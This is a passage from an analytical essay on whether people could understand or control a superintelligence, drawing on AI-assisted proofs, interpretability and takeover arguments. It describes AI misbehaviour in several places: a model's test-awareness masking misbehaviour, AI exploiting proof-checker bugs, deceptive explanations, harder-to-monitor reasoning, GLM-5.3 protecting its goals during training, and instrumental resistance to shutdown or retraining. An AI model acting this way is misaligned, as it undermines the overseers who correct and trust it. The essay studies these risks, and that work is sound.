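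The same reasoning is alarming if the machine's goal is bad. A kidnapper might make the same first few turns as the friend, but a passenger who knew the driver was a kidnapper could be nearly certain of ending up somewhere terrible without knowing the route. It is therefore unfair to dismiss a warning about superintelligence just because nobody can say exactly how the machine would win. But a warning without details is also hard to refute, so people who give one should provide good evidence about the machine's goals and abilities.

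Knowing a superintelligence's goal may not be enough to predict how it will act. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. A driver whose goal is to reach the airport on time might hit a cyclist on the way. In many real cases, people would know the goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better.

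Vingean uncertainty is also a problem for anyone who approves a machine's actions one at a time. The overseer may be unable to tell an excellent step from a harmful one, because both may look equally strange. Arbital notes that someone who builds a smarter agent has to judge its design without knowing exactly what it will do.

### Concepts beyond human reach

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known case for a permanent limit on human concepts in his 1989 article *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if the mind's ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. Human brains also evolved, so it would be surprising if they had no such limits. A property closed to us would be just as real, and a differently built mind might grasp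 it easily.

McGinn's own example was the link between the brain and consciousness. People can observe conscious experience by looking inward and brain cells by examining a brain, but neither method reveals both. McGinn saw no third way for humans to form the concept that would connect the two. He may be right, but the example doesn't prove much, because a problem people have failed to solve for centuries feels much the same as one they are unable to solve.

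The comparison with other species has the same weakness as Vinge's example of the dog, since people may already have crossed a threshold that animals have not, and there may be no second threshold above it. A goldfish seems to have no abstract understanding of anything, but people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can, in principle, explain anything that has an explanation. Computers are universal in a similar way. Early calculating machines each did one kind of job, but a modern computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so a better computer differs only in speed and memory. If minds are like this, a superintelligence would differ from people only in the same two ways, and people could use machines to make up the difference.

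Everyday experience gives this some support. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once, and few could multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone can do it with a pencil. Supporters of universality expect other difficult ideas to work the same way, with notes, diagrams and computers holding whatever doesn't fit in a person's working memory.

The theory of computation does not establish that humans could understand a superintelligence. With enough paper, a person could carry out any program by hand, including a superintelligent one. A network with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token, so at one a second the first token would take more than 6,000 years. The person would then be like the man in Searle's room, who gives good answers in Chinese without understanding them. Deutsch does not think that every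 computer is an explainer, so his view needs the further assumption, which nobody has proved, that a human mind could understand every explanation.

Whether humans could understand a superintelligence depends largely on whether they can always break ideas into small pieces. Paper can store any number of items, but a reader can think about only a few at a time. People get around this limit by combining several items into one concept. A student who has learned what a prime number is can use the concept without going through the definition again, and can build other concepts on it. If people can construct every idea this way, they can understand any idea with enough patience and paper. But some ideas might depend on 500 things interacting at once, with no useful way to group them. A person could then check every step and still not see why the result was true.

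Another problem is that people may not live long enough to understand some concepts. If a concept took 300 years of study, no individual could learn it, and a team could not simply divide the work as it could when building an airliner. But teaching gets faster. Calculus once challenged the best mathematicians in Europe, and now many teenagers learn it at school. Later generations might shorten the 300 years to 30, though there is no guarantee that the study time for every subject can be cut that much.

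It is also unclear who counts as universal. Many people would probably not discover quantum physics even if they never aged and had a computer. If universality is all or nothing, a sharp line should separate those people from the ones who could. If it comes in degrees, a machine might have more of it than any human. Deutsch's supporters can answer that understanding a theory is much easier than inventing it, and that people who give up may lack interest or good teaching.

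Neither side can easily use experience to settle whether some concepts are beyond all human understanding. Nobody has ever identified such a concept, but that would be true whether or not any existed.

Permanent limits on human understanding may matter less in practice than people in the debate assume. If a government has to decide by Friday whether to follow a machine's plan, a plan that takes fifty years to understand is no more useful than one that nobody could ever understand.

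### Yampolskiy's proofs

Yampolskiy goes further than McGinn and presents the limits on understanding as impossibility results. His proof of unpredictability formalizes Vinge's argument. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart. Since a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he concludes that no person can accurately predict its decisions.

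The proof supports only the claim about prediction, and only a strict version of it. Someone could foresee 99 decisions out of 100 without contradicting it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He also quotes Bostrom, who thought it fairly safe to predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, although people can still make AI safer. The impossibility doesn't follow from the proof alone. Most people can't predict how a computer will fill in a hard sudoku, but they know it will only write digits from 1 to 9. In principle, a guarantee can cover everything a machine might do without anyone predicting which of those things it will do. It is much harder to know whether anyone could give such a guarantee for a superintelligence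 acting in the world. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that no one could.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two further claims. The first is that some decisions of an advanced AI would have no explanation that was both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second is that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. His arguments support different senses of "cannot understand", and some are much better than others.

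One of them concerns internal workings. A lender's neural network might weigh a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant. A full list of the facts and weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. An explanation that mentioned only the two most important facts would be easy to follow, but it would leave out 98 others that might have changed the decision. This difficulty already affects ordinary systems. But complete accuracy is a very high standard. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas without listing its molecules. Similarly, if those two facts settle 99 applications out of 100, the short explanation tells most applicants what they need to know.

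Yampolskiy supports the same claim with a theorem about compression. He argues that a useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model, and that some strings of data cannot be shortened without losing information, because there are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The mathematics is right, but it describes strings picked at random. A trained network gets its weights from data full of regularities, so it may be far easier to summarise. An explanation of one decision also doesn't need to contain enough information to rebuild the model.

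He is more convincing when he argues that some explanations would take people too long to follow. He thinks the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it was correct. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. But proofs can be too long for anyone to check. A programmer could also, in principle, turn a neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements. People could read any one statement, but that would not help them understand the whole tree.

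Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved within a given system of axioms. He infers that some of an AI's decisions have no explanation. But if no proof exists, the machine must have reached its decision in some other way, which it might be able to describe.

His arguments about concepts are the weakest. He compares a superintelligence explaining itself to an adult telling a five-year-old where babies come from, but the child may well study biology fifteen years later, so this gap is temporary. He also predicts that people will be unable to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ only ranks people against each other, and on the usual scale about one person in 10^23 would score 250 or more. Far fewer people than that have ever lived,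 so the lack of such scores is no evidence about which concepts people can grasp.

Another argument, from Yampolskiy, is that a human could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. This would follow if understanding something meant having a separate mental state for each of its states. But a child can understand how a row of light switches works, even if the row is long enough to have more possible states than a brain.

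Finally, Yampolskiy compares people to simple computing devices, which cannot recognise some patterns that more powerful ones can. But he concedes that with infinite time people would belong to the same class as a superintelligence, which undermines the case that some concepts are permanently out of reach. The remaining claim, that people lack the speed and memory to understand a superintelligence, is more plausible and still serious.

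He also warns, without relying on any theorem, that an advanced AI could use what it knows about how people think to tailor false explanations to its listeners. Someone who can follow only a simplified account may not be able to tell an honest simplification from a lie.

### Limits on any mind

A machine far beyond human understanding could still be unable to predict many things. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a frictionless table where a ball bounces between three round disks arranged in a triangle. The group calculates that any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. An uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so no mind can predict its path any further. Even a measurement a million times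 finer would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

Systems in which tiny uncertainties grow like this are called chaotic. Chaos limits forecasting more than it limits action. A player with fast enough flippers could correct the ball's course after every bounce, and a superintelligence might likewise steer things it could not forecast. Broad predictions can also succeed where detailed ones fail. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on simple simulated worlds, some of which had predictable large-scale behaviour even though there was no shortcut for predicting every detail.

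Difficult calculations reduce the value of speed in a similar way. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so the number of possible continuations grows about thirtyfold with each move by either side. If a program that examines every continuation becomes a million times faster, it can look only about four such moves further ahead. Ignoring hopeless continuations can roughly double that gain.

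Mathematicians have proved that some problems require a minimum amount of work, however clever the solver is. For example, any method that sorts a billion names by comparing two at a time will sometimes need at least 28 billion comparisons. But most practical problems that people consider hard have no such proof, so a superintelligence might find shortcuts that humans have missed.

A superintelligence could not fully predict itself either. One contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) observes that if you could predict your own actions, you could deliberately do something else and make the prediction wrong. A theorem by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth, which Yampolskiy cites as support for incomprehensibility, implies that no agent, human or artificial, can meet a certain strict standard of understanding itself. A superintelligence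 that designed a smarter successor would also face Vinge's problem, because it could not foresee everything the new machine would do.

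## What people have understood of machines that outdo them

Nobody can yet test whether people could understand a superintelligence. But machines already outdo people at chess, Go and parts of mathematics, and people have tried hard to learn from them. If even a chess program relied on ideas that the best players could not grasp, the case that human understanding has permanent limits would be much stronger.

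### Lessons from chess and Go

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It never studied a human game, so nothing in its training steered it towards human ideas about chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues investigated whether it had developed ideas of its own and whether people could learn them.

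The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity on lines of play it preferred with its activity on lines it rejected, and looked for patterns that separated the two. They discarded patterns that a second chess network could not learn from examples, and patterns already common in human games. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining patterns. After studying AlphaZero's choices, all four did better on new positions.

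This is good evidence that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman machine has discovered for itself. But the researchers had already thrown out any concept the second network failed to learn, so they would probably have missed any unteachable concept AlphaZero had. The study also had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

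The evidence from Go covers many more people. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion alternative patterns of play and compared the chances of winning with those of the real moves. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more closely linked to good decisions.

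Some of this improvement could come from copying. A player who memorises the opening a program plays most often will make better moves without knowing why they are better. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people can benefit from a superhuman machine than that they understand it.

### Answers that are easy to follow once found

Some of the machines' discoveries need almost no explanation. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which helps secure internet traffic, depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without saying where they came from. Some people suspected a backdoor. An employee of the agency recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but people who searched for it didn't find it.

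In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what the company's models can do, published *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. An internal Claude model had worked out in under half an hour how the curves' seeds were generated. They came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. Because each seed is 160 bits long, the match could not be luck. People had missed the answer because they were looking in the wrong place, not because it required an idea they couldn't understand.

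The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near each point, because points close enough together never land on the same spot. According to the conjecture, any such map must also be reversible as a whole.

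In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who has the formula and can multiply fractions can confirm in a few minutes that the three points land together. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the example with a proof-checking program the same day (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

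At first the example looked like a huge coincidence, since more than a thousand terms in the determinant had to cancel. Mathematicians soon found a reason, and the next day Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, posted his own version of it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The explanation begins with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic comes from three different pairs, just as 30 is 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6, so you can't tell from the product alone which pair produced it. This is why three points can land on one spot. But if the two polynomials in a pair have no root in common, a slightly different pair gives a different cubic, so the map is still reversible near that pair.

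The pairs also had to form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify by calculation that they do when the right pairs are chosen, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach and explains which terms appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them. People can evidently understand most of a machine's discovery within a day and still be unable to explain why part of it works.

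### What a proof checker guarantees

Most new theorems are much harder to check than this counterexample. A computer can check a formal proof, which spells out every step down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean users share a library, Mathlib, of nearly 300,000 theorems that they can use in new proofs.

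Writing formal proofs used to be slow. It took about 20 years of human work to produce one for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September OpenAI's internal model settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes it as one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof with its announcement.

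If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. But somebody still has to check that the stated theorem is the intended one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The faulty version also allows zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

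Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both even and odd, no number would meet the condition, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof. Buzzard also counted about 38 of OpenAI's October results whose Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. For one famous theorem in algebra, the definitions alone take about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

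The checker could be wrong too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is sound.

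With these precautions, a formal proof is about as certain as human knowledge gets. Lean does not show why a theorem is true, which ideas in the proof are new, or whether they would help with other problems.

### From "alien craziness" to a lecture

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, digesting it and eventually building it into the standard theory of the field. AI has greatly accelerated the first two. Tao expects proofs to pile up at the later stages, a backlog he calls "proof indigestion".

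Mathematicians sometimes still verify a machine's proof themselves. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Verifying the proof required following its argument, and nine outside mathematicians did so, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

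OpenAI's mass release on 6 October was a harder test. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, described her efforts to understand the proof in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) and other posts on his blog.

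On the day of the release she told him that the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics. It relied on earlier results with no explanation of why known obstacles did not apply, and its central construction struck her as "some alien craziness". By the end of the month she had given two lectures on it and had studied it with several other experts, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. She could now identify the main innovation, a new kind of code that she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", and explain how it fitted into methods her colleagues already knew.

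Moshkovitz first reacted much as you'd expect a person to react to a concept beyond human reach. Yet about three weeks later she could explain the proof, so a feeling that something is alien is poor evidence that people can't understand it. Much of the difficulty came from bad writing. Tao complains that AI-written papers often explain trivial steps at length and the most original ones too briefly. He also thinks a proof can be too polished, because the awkward passages in a human paper often show readers which parts were difficult.

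AI companies can avoid some of this confusion by giving mathematicians time to understand a result before announcing it. Aaronson reports that Anthropic did this by paying two computer scientists to work out a model's idea for solving two famous computing problems faster, and to publish it under their own names. For an August result about the Riemann zeta function, two of Anthropic's own mathematicians worked to understand what Claude had done while Claude and another employee prepared a Lean version.

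In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Its system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem is that, for yes-or-no questions about data, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs on most random inputs. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof-checking software Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had read and understood it.

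Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by mid-October experts had also worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. They have so far not done the same for the full hypothesis.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so the risk of proving the wrong theorem was small. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Several checkers accepted the proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof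 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper with the code for the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He first said the code was more than 250,000 pages long, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000. At an hour a page, one person would need about 30 working years to read it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read the code through, and quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

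This is the clearest case so far of machine reasoning that people cannot follow in the time they have had, but it is much weaker evidence that they never will. The proof is only a couple of weeks old, and Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that even proofs by humans usually occupy mathematicians for months. Alpöge himself suspects most of the material is unnecessary.

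Proofs can also become much shorter. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. It had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages. Nobody knows whether the Riemann proof has a short version, but people are looking for the ideas behind the proof. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

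De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from, so an argument nobody understands is not a proof. By that standard, the Unique Games paper became a proof some weeks after its release, though nobody had changed its text. They could accept this, and their definition describes what many mathematicians want from their work. But the theorem was just as true on the first day, and a programmer who only needed to know whether it was true could have relied on it then.

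Authors can now publish important results without understanding them, and this has begun to affect how conferences work. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) sets out the committee's experimental rules for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each one needs a video in which an author explains the work. Earlier conferences drew about 800 submissions, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. The videos test whether an author understands the work, which the proof checker Lean can't do, but they test it only loosely, since an author could read out an explanation that an AI wrote.

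### Inside the models

Mathematicians can understand a proof without knowing anything about the network that produced it. Researchers have had only partial success in understanding how such networks work.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers studied how its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. They found patterns of internal activity linked to this recognition, and when they suppressed them, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The researchers had thus learned of a tendency to misbehave that the model's good behaviour in tests had partly hidden. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, calls the work influential in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

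More recent tools turn a model's internal activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "Jacobian lens" that reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table that shows how a small change in each input affects each output. Averaging many such tables gives a fixed rule for converting a layer's activity into words. If someone asks a model for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima, it may write only "sol", but a lens might also pick up "Peru". Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the method by sorting the activity into clusters and mostly discarding those that gave poor readings.

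Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text, and has found what it calls a mental workspace, containing thoughts that do not appear in the model's output. Such a translation could be fluent but wrong or incomplete. Researchers can test parts of it, for example by changing the activity and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, but they have no full account of the model's computation to compare it with.

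The leading teams have become less ambitious about fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to reach that full understanding, but now gives more attention to research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions suggest that nobody should count on full understanding soon, though they don't show that it is impossible.

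Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases the more capable model reveals less of its thinking, so researchers need better tools to know as much about it as they did about earlier models.

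### From slightly ahead to far ahead

The results from chess and mathematics count most against the claim that machines already use concepts people cannot grasp. For now, people cannot follow the machine's reasoning in the Riemann proof in the time available, and they still mostly cannot read the internal workings of any leading model. There is much less evidence about whether people can predict a machine's actions, because the grandmasters and mathematicians mostly studied what a machine had already done.

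All of this evidence comes from machines that are ahead of people in limited areas, and understanding may become much harder as the gap grows, partly because it takes time. OpenAI's model spent about three hours on each of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Aaronson, and solved around 370 of them. If five experts needed a month to digest each solution, the whole set would take about 155 person-years. More experts could share that work, but they could not speed it up as easily if each proof relied on the one before. A machine might produce a chain of twelve such proofs in a week, and experts who needed a month for each would take a year to understand the chain.

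More capable AI systems may also be better at explaining their work. Tao expects them to improve considerably at explaining proofs, and Moshkovitz has already had help from GPT-6 Astra. She and her colleagues could compare what it told them with a proof that Lean had certified, but a government that asked an AI system to explain an economic plan would have no certified version to check the explanation against.

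Chess and mathematics also give people an unusually good chance of understanding what a machine has done. People invented the rules of chess and the definitions in Mathlib, so even the strangest proof begins and ends with statements that some human already understands. If a machine developed its own theory of how economies work, the theory might start from ideas that no human understands.

The four people who studied AlphaZero's chess positions were among the best players in the world and already knew nearly everything that humans have discovered about the game. A beginner shown the same positions would probably have learned very little. If a future machine were as far ahead of these grandmasters as they are ahead of a beginner, they might learn just as little from its examples, at least without years of further study.

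## Whether people could control a superintelligence

A prime minister can order an army home without knowing how to fly a helicopter. A superintelligence whose reasoning nobody could follow might likewise do as it was told, and stop when someone told it to stop. People who expect it to do neither usually rely on three premises:

1. A superintelligence would have aims that differ from ours.
2. Its intelligence would give it the means to get its way.
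3. People could not reliably correct its aims or stop it.

The best-known defence of this argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They regard losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

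The philosopher Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing AI systems could gain vast power is not enough to show that people would lose theirs. A hospital that buys better scanners gives its radiologists more power over disease without taking any from the patients. But some kinds of power can't be held by both sides. If a machine can decide whether it stays switched on, for example, its operators can't. The argument that people would lose control works only if the machine would win conflicts over this kind of power.

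### Would its aims differ from ours?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people who fear a takeover are projecting their own nature onto machines. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives. AI did not evolve, so they think it would have a drive to dominate only if someone built it in.

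The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) also finds no reason to expect machines to have human motives such as a lust for power, but it adds that a machine could achieve nearly any goal better with more resources. MIRI's *The Problem* applies the same reasoning to survival. A machine can't pursue its goal while switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

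Suppose a machine scores 100 points for finishing the design of a bridge, and there is a 5 per cent chance that its operators will shut it down first. Its expected score is 95. If it could rule out a shutdown by giving up one point, its expected score would rise to 99, so it would have a reason to do so even if it didn't fear death. It would have a similar reason to prevent changes to its goals, because if the operators retrained it to design tunnels, it would probably never finish the bridge.

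This is a good reply to LeCun, but it applies only to systems that plan over long periods, have a model of the world that includes their operators, and have goals that a shutdown would obstruct. MIRI's own example of goal-directed behaviour, the chess program Stockfish, always plays to win and changes its plans as soon as something blocks them. Yet it has never resisted being shut down, because its goal and its model of the world cover only the chessboard. MIRI expects companies to build systems that do meet these conditions, since customers will pay for an AI that can finish a long project despite obstacles. That seems right, and today's AI agents are early attempts to build them.

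A machine could also have the goal of following its operators' current instructions. Obeying an order to shut down would then count as success. So the first premise depends more on which goals training produces than on whether machines have instincts.

MIRI doubts that developers can choose those goals reliably. Natural selection favoured people who ate well, but it produced a liking for sweet and fatty food, which helped people eat well only until they invented junk food. Training might similarly give a machine a substitute for the intended goal, and the two might lead to different behaviour only after the machine became powerful. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas developers can stop training, try out clever tests and change what they don't like. Kraus adds that they work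 for companies that need useful products and have to obey the law. Developers do have better tools than evolution had, but it is harder to say whether those tools are good enough, because a system can give the right answers on an ethics test without having the values the test was meant to detect.

Researchers now have some direct evidence about machines protecting their goals. In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons unprompted about how its actions during training will shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* adds that models sometimes describe their successors as future versions of themselves.

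LeCun's view doesn't fit this behaviour very well, since presumably nobody gave GLM-5.3 a drive to protect its goals. But GLM-5.3 behaved this way only occasionally, and models learn from text that includes decades of fiction and essays about machines doing the same. It may have been repeating a familiar idea rather than reasoning from its own goals. That would be only mildly reassuring, because the plan could have the same effects either way.

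A machine whose aims differ from people's also isn't always dangerous. For example, a preference for arched bridges over suspension bridges wouldn't cause people to lose control. MIRI responds that a machine pursuing almost any ambitious goal would compete with people for energy, materials and influence. This is plausible for a goal with no upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, but much less plausible for a goal like finishing one bridge within a budget.

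### Intelligence and power

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humans. Kraus reports that they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligence could find strategies that depend on science nobody has discovered. It could also think thousands of times faster than a person, remember far more and copy itself in minutes.

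In their April 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this confuses intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They argue that power is what matters and that intelligence is only one source of it. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A machine might design a perfect drug overnight, but it would still need a laboratory to make the drug, patients willing to try it and a regulator's permission to sell it.

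Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, similarly argues that intelligence alone doesn't bring political power. Physicists don't run the world. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and he would have far less power without that authority, however clever he was. Patel also mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although Britain gained enormously from having many people like him.

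Patel first defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many areas. Someone objected that by this standard the most powerful politicians must be the most intelligent people alive. Legg and Hutter's definition is very similar, but the objection doesn't really work against it because their range of environments includes ones where the agent starts with nothing. A dictator who succeeds in a palace full of frightened officials might do badly in a chemistry laboratory. Intelligence in this sense therefore excludes the position someone already holds, which is why Patel's distinction is worth making.

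One reader replied to Patel that a single politician is the wrong comparison, because an AI could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's skill with people, and run as thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goal. Human organisations spend much of their effort getting people with different aims to cooperate. Copies of one model might need less effort to cooperate, though their shared mistakes would remain a problem.

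People can also hand authority to AI voluntarily. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete others through ordinary capitalist competition, without one AI outthinking everyone. If a firm lets an AI system choose its suppliers, set its prices and hire its staff, the system gains power without having to plot for it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the group behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys can mislead, because doctors use AI for many routine tasks, such as transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024,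 up from 11 per cent the year before.

Those figures are old by AI standards, and neither side can learn much from them about how far people will trust the systems of the 2030s. But both sides are right to focus on that question, because external limits protect people only while people keep them in place. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that many of these limits "are (and should be)" external.

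Persuasion could turn intelligence into power fairly directly. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance limits both, and that skilled people with simple tools are already near the limit. AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateur forecasters who beat the professional pundits. Methods of combining forecasts later beat the best individuals, so someone could have mistaken each earlier record for the limit.

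Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed level of human ability, since people will use AI tools too and become more capable as the machines do. This argument holds as long as the person still contributes something. In chess, a person who helps a strong program now adds little or nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasting to be different because it gains less from huge amounts of calculation. They may be right, but they have less reason to be confident about persuasion.

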